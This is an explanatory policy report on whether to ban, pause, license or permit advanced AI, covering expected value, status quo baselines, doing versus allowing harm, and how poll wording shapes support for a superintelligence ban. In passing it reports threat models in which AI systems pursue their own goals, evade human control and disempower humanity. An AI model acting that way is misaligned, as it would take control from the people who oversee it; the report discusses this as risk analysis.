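# Whether to prevent or permit a risky technology, and how the choice applies to advanced AI

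## What it means to prevent or permit a risky technology

Whether to prevent or permit a risky technology is a question of public policy and ethics. It arises when a new technology could bring large benefits or cause a catastrophe, and someone has to decide before anyone knows which. Governments have faced this question with nuclear power, genetic engineering and new medicines. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now draws the most attention. Its developers hope it will help cure diseases, but they also warn that humans could lose control of it.

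Part of the difficulty is timing. The *UCLA Law Review* article *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how the benefits of an innovation tend to be concrete, immediate, and collectible by particular people and firms, while the harms tend to come later, to be diffuse, and to fall on the public at large. So people have good reason to adopt a technology well before anyone understands what it may do. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, gave the best-known statement of the problem. He argued that regulators know too little about a technology's effects early on to control it well, and that by the time they know enough, industries and users have grown up around it and resist control.

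In practice, this dilemma has often been less severe than it sounds. Rich democracies cleaned up their cars only after putting millions of dirty ones on the road, and the article finds the same delay and recovery across much environmental regulation. But recovery is possible only when the damage is gradual and reversible. If it is sudden or permanent, later regulation can't fix it, and a society that lets a technology spread while it gathers evidence may already have made a fatal choice.

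### From a permanent ban to active promotion

In this report, preventing a technology means stopping people from building or using it, temporarily or permanently, by law, agreement or self-restraint. Permitting it means letting people build or use it, with or without conditions.

| Option | What developers may do | Familiar example |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | Nothing, and no date or condition lifts the ban | Chemical weapons, under the 1993 convention |
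| Pause until a condition is met | Nothing for now; work resumes once the condition holds | The US government's 2014 halt on funding some experiments that make viruses more dangerous, which it lifted in 2017 after adopting a review process |
| Licence before release | Build and test, but sell only after a regulator approves | Prescription drugs, airliners |
| Release with liability | Sell without asking, and pay for harm afterwards | Most household goods |
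| Active promotion | Sell, with public money or other official help | Solar panels, in countries that subsidise them |

The ban and the pause are forms of prevention, and the other three are forms of permission. Someone who wants "regulation" could mean almost any row except the last.

Liability is the least obvious of the five, since no official looks at the product before it goes on sale. Instead, the threat of damages is supposed to make the seller careful. Under strict liability, a maker pays for the harm a defective product does even if nobody was negligent. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the European Union treats standalone software as a product under such a rule from 9 December 2026. David Sacks, the Trump adviser in that title, prefers product liability to an approval process for AI. Liability works only if the victims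 are still alive to sue and the firm has enough money to pay them.

Thierer (2013), in *Technopanics*, a critique of exaggerated fears about information technology, uses hammers to illustrate the same range of responses. Hammers injure people and are occasionally used to kill, so a society could ban them, license them, require lessons, or print a warning on the handle. Thierer's list runs from prohibition through "anticipatory regulation", which includes licensing, to resiliency and adaptation, which mean education, labelling and learning to live with a tool's risks. These softer responses act mostly on the people who use a technology, and a government can add them to any form of permission. Thierer also points out that regulation sometimes turns into a ban, and that governments often replace a futile ban with regulation.

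People disagree about where prevention ends and permission begins. Thierer classifies a rule as prohibition if it bars everyone from using a technology until its makers have proved that it will cause no harm. This is fair, because not even a hammer's maker could prove that. A statement first issued in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, roughly AI far beyond the best human minds, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, says it is not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures (quoted in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

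Adequate safety is a lower bar than proof of no harm, so Thierer and Russell could both be right about their own rule. The practical effect of a rule depends on whether anyone can meet its condition, and how soon. It would work like a slow licensing process if developers could meet the condition in two years, but would amount to a permanent ban if nobody ever could. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) expect something closer to a permanent ban. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that favours an eventual worldwide halt to the most advanced AI work, and they think it might take decades of research to provide the assurance needed to resume that work.

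A policy can also prevent one class of system while permitting others. Several signatories of the 2025 statement want AI tools for medicine and energy to go ahead, and argue that nobody needs superintelligence to get those benefits. The statement's preamble, reprinted in *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, likewise associates tools with "unprecedented health and prosperity" and superintelligence with possible extinction. If the benefits and the risk can be separated this way, much of the dilemma goes away. Leading developers do not accept that they can. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, and ask instead for a limit on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

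A policy may also forbid the technology to everyone but one builder. Barnett and Scher describe a possible US national project, in which the American government races to develop advanced AI and takes control of its development everywhere else. This policy would promote the technology within the project while preventing others from developing it. They also distinguish halting AI development from having the technical, legal and institutional means to halt it on demand, which they call an Off Switch. A government could build an Off Switch without yet halting any development.

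Public debate has often considered only a few of these options. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, lists three prominent proposals for AI: no restraints, a voluntary halt by every great power, and a single government-led project seeking a monopoly. The list does not include licensing or liability, the usual ways of handling dangerous products.

### The two mistakes

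People choose whether to prevent or permit a technology before they know what it will do, so the choice can go wrong in two ways. Wrongful permission is allowing a technology that turns out to do catastrophic harm, and wrongful prevention is stopping one that would have done more good than harm. A regulator deciding whether to approve a new drug could make either mistake.

| | The drug is in fact beneficial | The drug is in fact harmful |
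|---|---|---|
| **Prevent** | Wrongful prevention: patients go without a treatment that would have helped them | Correct: nobody takes it and nobody is hurt |
| **Permit** | Correct: patients recover | Wrongful permission: the drug injures or kills the people who take it |

In the late 1950s and early 1960s, West Germany permitted the sale of the sedative thalidomide while the United States prevented it. A West German firm began selling the drug in 1957, and thousands of children were born with damaged limbs before the firm withdrew it in 1961. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking the applicant for more evidence, and the drug did not reach the American market in those years.

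When a technology is wrongly prevented, people can seldom trace the harm to the decision. If a regulator delays a good heart drug for three years, patients it would have saved die of heart disease, and their families have no reason to connect the deaths with the delay. The mistake is just as serious when it is hard to see, and it is harder to discover and correct because a drug that nobody takes generates no evidence about its effects.

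Unless the evidence improves, a stricter standard of proof keeps out more good drugs along with more harmful ones, and a looser standard lets in more of both. Better evidence lets regulators approve fewer harmful drugs and reject fewer good ones. Drug regulators get it from trials on a few hundred volunteers before millions of people take a medicine. A bad result is terrible for the volunteers, but it leaves everyone else unharmed and better informed. It is far from clear that a very powerful AI system could be tested this way.

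### Superintelligence, existential risk and expected value

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, including scientific research, programming, strategy and persuasion. Chess programs have beaten world champions since the 1990s, but they are not superintelligent because they can only play chess. People have great hopes and fears about superintelligence because it would surpass humans in all these areas at once.

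What a ban would cover depends on how it defines the technology, and definitions differ. The Future of Life Institute's release sets the threshold at outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Senator Sanders and Representative Casar of their US bill, sets a considerably lower one. It includes any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. Read literally, that might include some models already on sale. A person could reasonably support a ban under one definition and oppose it under the other.

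An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects even if people survive. Barnett and Scher's list of dangers from AI includes an example of each. AI systems could pursue their own goals and disempower humanity, which Barnett and Scher think would probably end in extinction, or a stable worldwide dictatorship could arise that nobody can later remove. Most catastrophes are far less severe. The 1986 reactor fire at Chernobyl killed roughly 35 people soon afterwards, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives a projection of about 4,000 early deaths from cancer. The rest of the world carried on, and reactor engineers learned from the accident. Humanity could not recover in this way from an existential catastrophe.

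Expected value is a way of putting a good outcome and a bad one on the same scale when either might happen. One multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose a drug has a 90% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 10% chance of costing 5,000. The expected value of permitting it, in lives, is

0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 5,000 = 900 − 500 = +400.

If preventing the drug leaves things as they are, with a value of zero, then permitting it has the higher expected value, even though the possible loss is five times the possible gain. If the chance of harm rises to 20%, the expected value of permitting it becomes 800 − 1,000 = −200, so prevention is better. The figure of +400 is the average result over many repetitions of such a gamble, not a forecast for a single one, in which the drug will either save 1,000 people or kill 5,000.

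The expected-value calculation is the same for superintelligence, but its inputs are much less certain. A drug regulator can use frequencies observed in trials. No such frequencies exist for superintelligence, so any probability of disaster is a judgment, and informed people disagree widely. There is also no agreed figure for how bad extinction would be. And if humanity gambled its existence and lost, there would be no later gambles to offset the loss. These conditions raise a serious question about whether expected value is still the right guide, and the method for comparing the two mistakes depends on the answer.

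A single probability can also mislead by making the risk look fixed. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk depends on how carefully developers train and test their systems and whether they hold one back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice". For him the important question is *how* to build AI, and the conditions attached to permission can make the danger very small. Barnett and Scher think the field has little understanding of how these systems work and no robust means of controlling them, so conditions short of a halt would leave the danger unacceptably high. The disagreement is largely about facts, since Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, and Barnett and Scher would let development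 resume once there was justified confidence that it could go ahead without catastrophe.

### Why the question is live in December 2026

Legislators are now considering most of the options between banning advanced AI and permitting it. Bills in the United States and the United Kingdom seek to ban superintelligent AI (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*), and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. Other bills in Congress would permit advanced AI under a licence or other government checks (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). On 30 November, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also spoke in favour of limits, within hours of one another (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Sacks calls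 the plan proposed by Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only large firms can afford to follow. The safety experts in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) object that the plan would still allow dangerous progress. Amodei first publicly called for a slowdown in September, and eleven weeks later VandeHei and Allen could point to no new laws.

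## State what happens if nobody intervenes

Judging any of these bills requires a baseline, which is a forecast of what would happen if nobody intervened. The two sides often start from different baselines without noticing, because each calls its own "the status quo".

### Three meanings of the status quo

The phrase can mean the present state of the world, in which superintelligence does not exist. It can mean the present course, in which companies keep building more capable systems. Or it can mean the present law, which lets American companies do this without first getting permission.

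The state of the world, the course it is on and the law do not always change together. Senator Sanders's proposed ban would change both the course and the law to preserve the present state of the world. Building superintelligence would continue the present course under present law, but would probably change the world more than any ban could. If investors stopped paying for new data centres next year, the course would change and the law would stay the same.

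Each side can describe the other's option as a change from the status quo. Supporters of a ban can say that companies are about to introduce something new and dangerous. Opponents can say that a ban would halt a large industry and take away a freedom its members now have. Both descriptions are accurate, so neither is enough for a government to decide whether to impose a ban.

The natural baseline for comparing consequences is the present course under existing law, because that is what will continue if nobody intervenes. This course has no special moral standing, and a country may have excellent reasons to leave it. But anyone who wants to leave it through a ban also needs to forecast the world after the ban, rather than assume it would look like the world today.

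### Freezing a technology does not freeze society

Louis Anslow, a writer who runs an archive of past fears about technology, has criticised the habit of treating stagnation as safer than progress. David Manheim takes up the point in *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, which describes the mistake of assuming that if a technology stays as it is, society will too. He gives the example of the campaign against nuclear power, which led to more coal being burned because demand for electricity kept growing.

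If every AI company stopped development today, people would still use existing systems to spread disinformation, and employers would still find new jobs to automate with them. Manheim doubts that even undoing the last five years of AI progress would relieve the pressure on artists, writers and middle-class workers. But it would remove productivity gains that could help pay for a basic income.

One commenter, who had worked on regulation in both industries, called the nuclear comparison poor and thought public hostility was partly why nuclear power became so safe. Manheim agreed that the industries differ and claimed only that people make the same error about both.

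Manheim describes the choice as a trade-off between risks, and writes that "the perils of stasis aren't necessarily greater than those of progress". Someone who accepts this could still want to accelerate AI, to speed up protective technologies so that they arrive before dangerous ones, or to shut AI development down.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give a mathematical version of the case against stasis. Suppose that at today's level of technology there is a constant yearly hazard δ of an existential catastrophe. If technology then stays at that level for good, the chance of surviving *t* years is

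e^(−δt),

which falls towards zero as *t* grows. With a hazard of 0.1% a year, the chance of catastrophe is about 2% over twenty years and 63% over a thousand. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to 1924. The yearly danger might be lower, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if they replayed the century often enough, one of those standoffs would presumably end in disaster. On this model, moving faster through a dangerous period can improve humanity's long-run chances.

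That conclusion holds only if the world is heading towards technologies that eventually make it very safe, and if the acceleration speeds up every relevant technology evenly, including the protective ones. Accelerating AI alone would not meet the second condition. The result also changes if the danger comes from invention itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that stagnation can then lower the risk, because nobody carries out the most dangerous experiments.

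*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) makes the same distinction for AI. State hazard is the danger of having a system of a given capability in the world, and step hazard is the danger of advancing to a stronger one. A pause removes the step hazard for as long as it lasts, but the state hazard continues. In the model from *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the state hazard then shrinks as researchers learn more about safety.

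The same model covers the rise from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything, and assigns three quarters of the total hazard to the second half of that rise. If this is roughly right, freezing AI at a low level would avoid most, though not all, of the danger. But the numbers are based on forecasters' judgments rather than measurements.

### Roulette or surgery

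In remarks that Fortune (2026) reported, Stuart Russell accused governments of a "total dereliction of duty" for letting private companies play Russian roulette with every human being. The baseline in this comparison is safe, because someone who refuses to play Russian roulette walks away unharmed.

Nick Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that humanity will suffer harm even if it doesn't build superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and without a great medical advance everyone now alive will die too. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. A patient with severe heart disease may have only months to live. A bypass operation could kill them at once or give them many more years in better health. They could wait for a more skilful surgeon, but might die in the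 meantime.

This analogy describes the baseline better than roulette does. It also allows that waiting may make the operation safer, whereas the odds in roulette stay the same. Bostrom then calculates how much risk and delay would be best for people alive today. But the analogy needs checking before anyone relies on such a calculation, because it differs from the AI case in at least three ways.

A surgical patient consents to the operation, but Russell complained that companies are gambling with other people's lives. His objection holds even if the odds are good, because a surgeon who operates on a competent adult without asking does wrong even if the operation succeeds. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, makes informed consent central to a reply to Bostrom, and rejects the paternalism of offering people radically longer lives at a 95% risk of killing everyone. A commenter in the LessWrong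 discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* adds that people also want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children.

Consent alone cannot settle the matter, because no one could obtain it from eight billion people. Requiring everyone's agreement before building the technology would amount to a ban, and the people dying now have not agreed to a ban either. A collective procedure, such as a vote or a treaty, would have to replace individual consent, and either outcome would overrule many people.

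The surgical patient also bears the risk alone, and is the same person who might be cured. With superintelligence, a healthy ten-year-old and an 85-year-old with cancer would face the same catastrophe, but the child has far more to lose from it and more time to wait for a safer attempt. Bostrom accepts that the best date for superintelligence differs from person to person, and that the old, sick and poor should generally prefer an earlier one. But a single date would apply to billions of people with conflicting interests.

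Finally, a failed bypass leaves the patient's grandchildren alive, whereas human extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. Bostrom deliberately leaves those later generations out by adopting a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. He also cites his 2003 work, which showed that when future generations do count, even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it lowered existential risk.

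In another thread about *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a defender of the paper replies that voters and governments give little weight to people in future millennia anyway, and not much to foreigners alive today. That is probably true, but it does not show that voters and governments are right to do so.

Every individual is dying, but humanity is not, because new generations replace those who die. Humanity does face some continuing existential risk from other technologies, which Bostrom expects to grow. That risk is a reason to want protection, but such a catastrophe is much less certain than the death of an untreated heart patient. The surgery analogy therefore fits an ill individual much better than it fits the species.

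### Doing harm and allowing it

Bostrom's comparison puts deaths from AI and deaths from disease on the same scale. Many people would object that the two are morally different, because a company that builds a lethal system kills people, while a government that delays a cure only lets people die. Philosophers have long disputed whether this difference matters, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* surveys the debate.

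Philippa Foot distinguished doing harm from allowing it by how a person relates to the sequence of events that leads to the harm. People do harm if they start the sequence or keep it going when it would otherwise have stopped. They allow harm if they fail to stop the sequence or remove a barrier that would have stopped it. Foot thought doing harm was usually harder to justify because it violates a right against interference, and such rights are generally stronger than rights to be helped.

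Warren Quinn agreed about the rights but drew the line differently. For Quinn, someone does harm when their most direct contribution to it is an action, either their own or that of an object acting for them. Suppose a train passenger could stop the train before it hits a person on the track, but lets it run because they want to reach their destination. In Quinn's view, this counts as killing the person, because the train's motion serves the passenger's purpose.

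Shelly Kagan doubts that anyone can draw the line between doing and allowing harm in a way that both fits ordinary judgments and matters morally. One test is whether the harm would have happened if the agent had never existed. Kagan's counterexample is a king who refuses food to his starving younger brother. Had the king never existed, the brother would have inherited the throne and eaten well, so by this test the refusal is killing, although the king plainly only lets his brother die. A looser test is whether the harm would have happened if the agent had behaved differently. But this removes the distinction, since a bystander who watches someone drown could have behaved differently too. Foot's and Quinn's accounts avoid these tests, but they conflict in some cases.

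A developer is the easiest actor to classify. If a company trains and releases a system that kills people, it has started the harmful sequence. If the company learns that a system already in use has become dangerous, but keeps it running to make money, the company resembles Quinn's passenger. The fact that a rival would have built the same system does not excuse the company. The philosopher Frances Howard-Snyder describes a Gestapo officer who tortures a prisoner to death, when a colleague would have done the same if the officer had stayed at home. The colleague's readiness does not make the officer less guilty.

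On Foot's account, a government that permits AI development seems merely to allow any harm that follows. This holds even if the government repeals a safety rule, because Foot counts removing a barrier as allowing. If the government pays for the work or runs the project itself, it helps to keep going the sequence of events that leads to harm, so the excuse that it merely allowed the harm is much weaker.

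A ban is harder to classify, because it doesn't cause cancer but may stop someone else from curing it. Philosophers discuss a similar case in which a firefighter places a net under a person falling from a burning building and an enemy pulls the net away. Most people would say that the enemy kills the person. Matthew Hanser puts such acts in a separate category, preventing people from being saved. He considers them no worse than allowing harm, other things being equal, but worse if the agent did not own what the victim needed.

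Because an AI company's computers do not belong to the state, on Hanser's view the state would need a stronger justification for a ban that blocked a cure than for a refusal to fund one. But the comparison with a firefighter's net is weak, because a net is there to catch people, whereas superintelligence might save the sick or kill everyone.

### Whether a government can merely allow something

The philosopher Frances Kamm holds that the right baseline for telling doing from allowing is usually what would happen if the agent did not intervene. That baseline is clear enough for a passer-by at a pond, but Sunstein and Vermeule (2006) argue in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* that a government has no such neutral position. It always has some policy, and keeping the old one is a choice. A court that refuses to stop a factory from polluting a neighbour's air, for example, has given the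 factory a right to pollute.

The legal scholars Sunstein and Vermeule apply this to the death penalty. They assume, for the sake of argument, that each execution deters about eighteen murders, an estimate from one study in a literature that other researchers had attacked. If so, a state that chose not to have the death penalty would be choosing more deaths, and could not excuse them as the result of an omission. They anticipate the objection that the state intends its executions but not the murders. They answer that a regulator who rejects a life-saving rule for cars or drugs does not intend the resulting deaths either, and that the lack of intent hardly excuses the decision.

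*Killing in Good Conscience*, a reply in a criminal law journal, objects that the same logic would justify other injustices by the state as well as executions. This is a serious problem for the conclusion about executions, since a state might claim it could save lives by framing an innocent person. It is less of a problem for the choice between permitting and banning AI, because neither option requires the state to kill anyone deliberately.

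So a government that permits superintelligence is answerable if a company then causes a catastrophe, just as a government that bans it is answerable for the deaths from disease that superintelligence could have prevented. One policy may still be far worse than the other. Sunstein and Vermeule confine their argument to governments, so it doesn't give a private company a similar reason to treat building and not building alike.

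### Three baselines for the next twenty years

A full statement of the baseline would include, for example, the number of deaths expected over the period. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 1.24 billion over the twenty years to the end of 2046. This assumes a constant rate for simplicity, though an ageing population would push the total higher.

Suppose that, on the present course, companies build superintelligence at the end of 2031. If it goes well, new treatments halve the death rate five years later, after trials and manufacture. If it goes as badly as possible, everyone dies when it arrives. In the slower case, superintelligence arrives two years later. Gan reports that Amodei thinks slowing could give safety work a "year or two", and two years is the upper end of that range. Nobody knows the real dates or the size of the medical benefit.

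| | Development continues | Development stops at today's systems | Development slows by two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deaths by the end of 2046** | 930 million if it goes well; everyone if it goes as badly as possible | 1.24 billion, plus any that existing AI causes | 990 million if it goes well; everyone if it goes as badly as possible |
| **Benefits** | New treatments from 2036, and perhaps better defences against pandemics and war | New uses for existing AI, and ordinary medical progress | The same as if development continues, two years later |
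| **Hazards** | Loss of control over new systems; misuse of increasingly powerful ones | Misuse of existing systems; job losses; secret development; abuse of the powers needed to enforce the halt | Those of continued development, with more time for safety research and more time for a rival to catch up |

The largest uncertainty in the first column is the probability of the worst outcome. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, reports that many people put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%. Gan uses a forecasting group's figure of 75% for full-speed development, but that is the chance of an irreversible loss of human control, which people might survive.

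The table's single number for stopping applies only if everyone obeys the halt, so stopping is less simple than it looks. The draft treaty acknowledges that its halt would forgo beneficial uses of AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and create some risk of authoritarian rule, though its drafters think this risk is smaller than under the present course. Bostrom adds that a halt would prolong exposure to dangers that more advanced AI might help reduce.

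Slowing down is safer than continuing only if researchers use the extra time to make the systems safer. As Gan points out, slowing down by itself spreads the same advances over more months, which adds state hazard and leaves the step hazard unchanged. In Gan's scenario, a company that puts all its computing power into safety research before resuming development cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, while its customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. That result depends on safety research being reasonably productive, which nobody has measured.

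On these assumptions, the two-year delay would lead to about 62 million extra deaths if superintelligence would have gone well anyway, and stopping would lead to 310 million. The twenty-year horizon makes stopping look better than a longer one would, because it leaves out the lives that successful treatments would save after 2046. It also leaves out every later generation that extinction would prevent. Counting deaths over a longer period does not solve this. Over two centuries, the count would favour extinction over stopping, because nobody would be left to die. Bostrom avoids this absurd result by counting the years people can expect to live instead.

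## Check for effects of wording, status quo bias and omission bias

People who accept the same forecasts can still disagree for reasons that have little to do with AI, such as the wording of the question, which option is already in place, or whether the harm would come from acting or from doing nothing. Researchers have measured all of these effects in experiments, but mostly for choices with far lower stakes, such as those about electricity bills and vaccines.

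### Forbidding something and not allowing it

Poll answers can depend on whether a question says "allow" or "forbid", even though a government that does not allow something forbids it. In a split-ballot experiment published in 1941, the American opinion researcher Donald Rugg asked one group whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and a comparable group whether it should forbid them. According to *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion*, 75% of the first group were against allowing the speeches, but only 54% of the second group wanted to forbid them. Since the groups differed only in the question they heard, the 21-point gap almost certainly came from the verb.

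Hippler and Schwarz (1986), in *Not forbidding isn't allowing*, traced the gap to people who don't much care either way. In four experiments with 1,008 German adults, these people tended to say no both when asked whether the government should forbid something and when asked whether it should allow it. Suppose 40% of the public want something stopped, 30% want it to go ahead, and 30% don't mind. If those who don't mind answer no to both questions, a pollster who asks about forbidding it will report that 40% are in favour, and one who asks about allowing it will report that 70% are against.

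Holleman's *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* (1999) tested whether questions worded with "forbid" and "allow" measure the same opinion. Two experiments, one on environmental issues and one on ethnic groups, showed that they do, but that people translate the opinion into a yes or a no differently depending on the verb. Holleman's *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* (2006) reported ten more experiments on this translation. The leading theory was that people with moderate views avoid both "yes, forbid" and "yes, allow" because they sound extreme, but this explained only part of the difference in answers. The answers to "allow" questions also had less definite meanings, so those questions measured opinion less consistently.

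Rugg's 75% and 54% could therefore both accurately describe the same public. No standard correction exists for "not allow" wording, so we can't simply subtract 21 points from any AI poll that uses it. *Wording Effects in Survey Research Using Meta-Analysis to Explain the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* (2010), which pools the research since 1940, found that the effect is large on average but varies enormously from one question to another.

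The verb may also affect how people respond to a campaign. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* reports three experiments with 655 participants, who read arguments for and against genetically modified organisms, euthanasia or barbecues in public places. Participants who considered whether to forbid something moved further from their original opinion than those who considered whether to allow it. If this holds for AI, voters on both sides would be more open to persuasion in a referendum on forbidding superintelligence than in one on allowing it.

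### How answers about AI change with the question

About 64% of American adults think that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The institute has a stake in this result because it issued the 2025 statement calling for a prohibition. The 64% includes 30% who would never allow superhuman AI, according to the pollster's own report, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). That leaves about 34% who would permit it once it is proven safe and controllable.

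The AI Policy Institute, a research and polling organisation, tested how much such results depend on the alternative offered. Its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) concludes that most voters want safe deployment rather than a ban or no rules at all. The poll's full wording is in the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026). Two other surveys help put these results in context. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) repeats the language of the 2025 statement, and the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center published *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

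| Sponsor and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025, 2,000 adults | How should superhuman AI be developed, if at all? | 64% only once proven safe and controllable, or never |
| Future of Life Institute, February 2026, 1,004 likely voters | Agree or disagree: prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, with strong public support | 69% agree, 9% disagree, 24% not sure |
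| AI Policy Institute, June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Agree or disagree: no company should build smarter-than-human AI before showing that it can control it | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
| Same survey | A temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, or no regulation? | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| Same survey | The same temporary ban, or mandatory guardrails? | 21% ban, 66% guardrails |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026, 1,320 adults | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | 68% too little, 22% about right, 8% too much |

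Support for essentially the same ban fell by 42 points when the alternative changed from no regulation to guardrails. The AI Policy Institute found a similar pattern with data centres. 57% of voters preferred to keep new data centres out of their community when the only alternative was one with no AI rules, but 38% did when the alternative came with guardrails. The institute concludes that many people who choose a ban are rejecting an unregulated industry and would accept a milder policy.

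This is a reasonable reading, but the guardrails option was easy to choose. It required companies to prevent their systems from evading human control, and did not mention that nobody may know how to do this. Barnett and Scher, who think no robust means of control exists, would object that voters were choosing something no government can yet deliver. The question also didn't mention that guardrails might slow innovation. The AI Policy Institute says its central questions present regulation together with the counterargument, but this one includes no argument against guardrails.

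The 82% result, which appears to show strong support for a conditional ban, differs from the 21% result partly because the questions cover different systems. One concerns AI smarter than humans, and the other concerns anything more powerful than today's AI, which might include next year's models. A voter could consistently want to prohibit the first and regulate the second.

*The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) reviews experiments on question design and finds that naming a real alternative often changes the results a great deal, while adding "or oppose" to "do you favour" changes little. It also describes respondents' tendency to agree with whatever statement the pollster reads out. In one experiment, 59.6% of respondents agreed that individuals were more to blame for crime than social conditions, but only 43.2% of a comparable group disagreed with the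 opposite statement, although the two figures should have matched.

The February 2026 survey probably has the same problem, since it also asked people to agree or disagree. About a quarter of its respondents were unsure about prohibiting superintelligence, compared with 13% or 14% for neighbouring statements, such as whether people should be able to shut powerful systems down. The public seems more certain that humans should stay in control than that a prohibition is the way to achieve this.

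Another difficulty is that people asked to rate policies one at a time can support policies that contradict each other. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 52% of respondents who worked in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development. An even larger share of these workers supported heavily regulated development, so at least a few must have supported both. The survey also asked whether certain risks were good or bad reasons *not* to develop superhuman AI, and about 23% called the potential extinction of humanity a bad reason. A few may have meant it, but many probably misread the double negative.

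Some poll results hold when the question is reworded. The AI Policy Institute asked about government oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. Support was lowest when the question quoted critics' worries about government influence and slower American development. In a 2025 survey of 1,202 adults by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, majorities of both parties were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation. Majorities still favoured all five domestic proposals in the survey. Annenberg's question offered "too much" and "about the right amount" alongside "too little", and about two thirds still chose "too little".

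An experiment in seven countries does not rely on any single wording. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed pairs of hypothetical AI policies to 14,239 people and asked which they preferred. The policies varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, who would enforce them, and whether they were national or international. People chose policies that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. The preference appeared in every country, though in China it was too weak to be statistically significant. The policies concerned AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, so the result does not measure support for banning superintelligence.

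Evidence on a ban itself is much less stable. In September 2026, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reported strong support for a pause and a ban on superintelligence. The same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In October, Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* reported that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent systems. Someone could hold all three views, since a person can oppose what companies are doing and want them to proceed more slowly. A legislator can fairly cite these polls as support for tighter control, but not as proof that most voters would choose a ban over strict licensing. AI Policy Institute's *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation* reported that 80%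 of voters, given four options ranging from a pause to free development, chose mandated standards, under which a government board would have to certify each new model before release.

Polls also differ on how worried people are. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% of respondents concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters from a few months earlier, in which only 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. People can reasonably be concerned about something they think unlikely. But just 6% of the voters in Jain's survey put AI among their two most important issues, which suggests that many don't hold their views on it firmly.

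### Experiments on status quo bias

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. Few experiments easily show that a preference is irrational in this sense. In one experiment the paper describes, researchers gave some students a decorated mug and others a large chocolate bar, then offered everyone the chance to swap. About 90% kept what they had. Since the researchers handed out the gifts at random, roughly half the students should have wanted to trade. But the students may have become attached to their gifts, in which case keeping them was not irrational.

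William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser found that people preferred the status quo even when they had little reason to be attached to it. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), they asked people to imagine inheriting money and choosing between a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills and municipal bonds. Others were given the same choice but told that much of the inheritance was already in one of these investments and that switching would cost almost nothing. People chose an investment much more often when the money was already in it.

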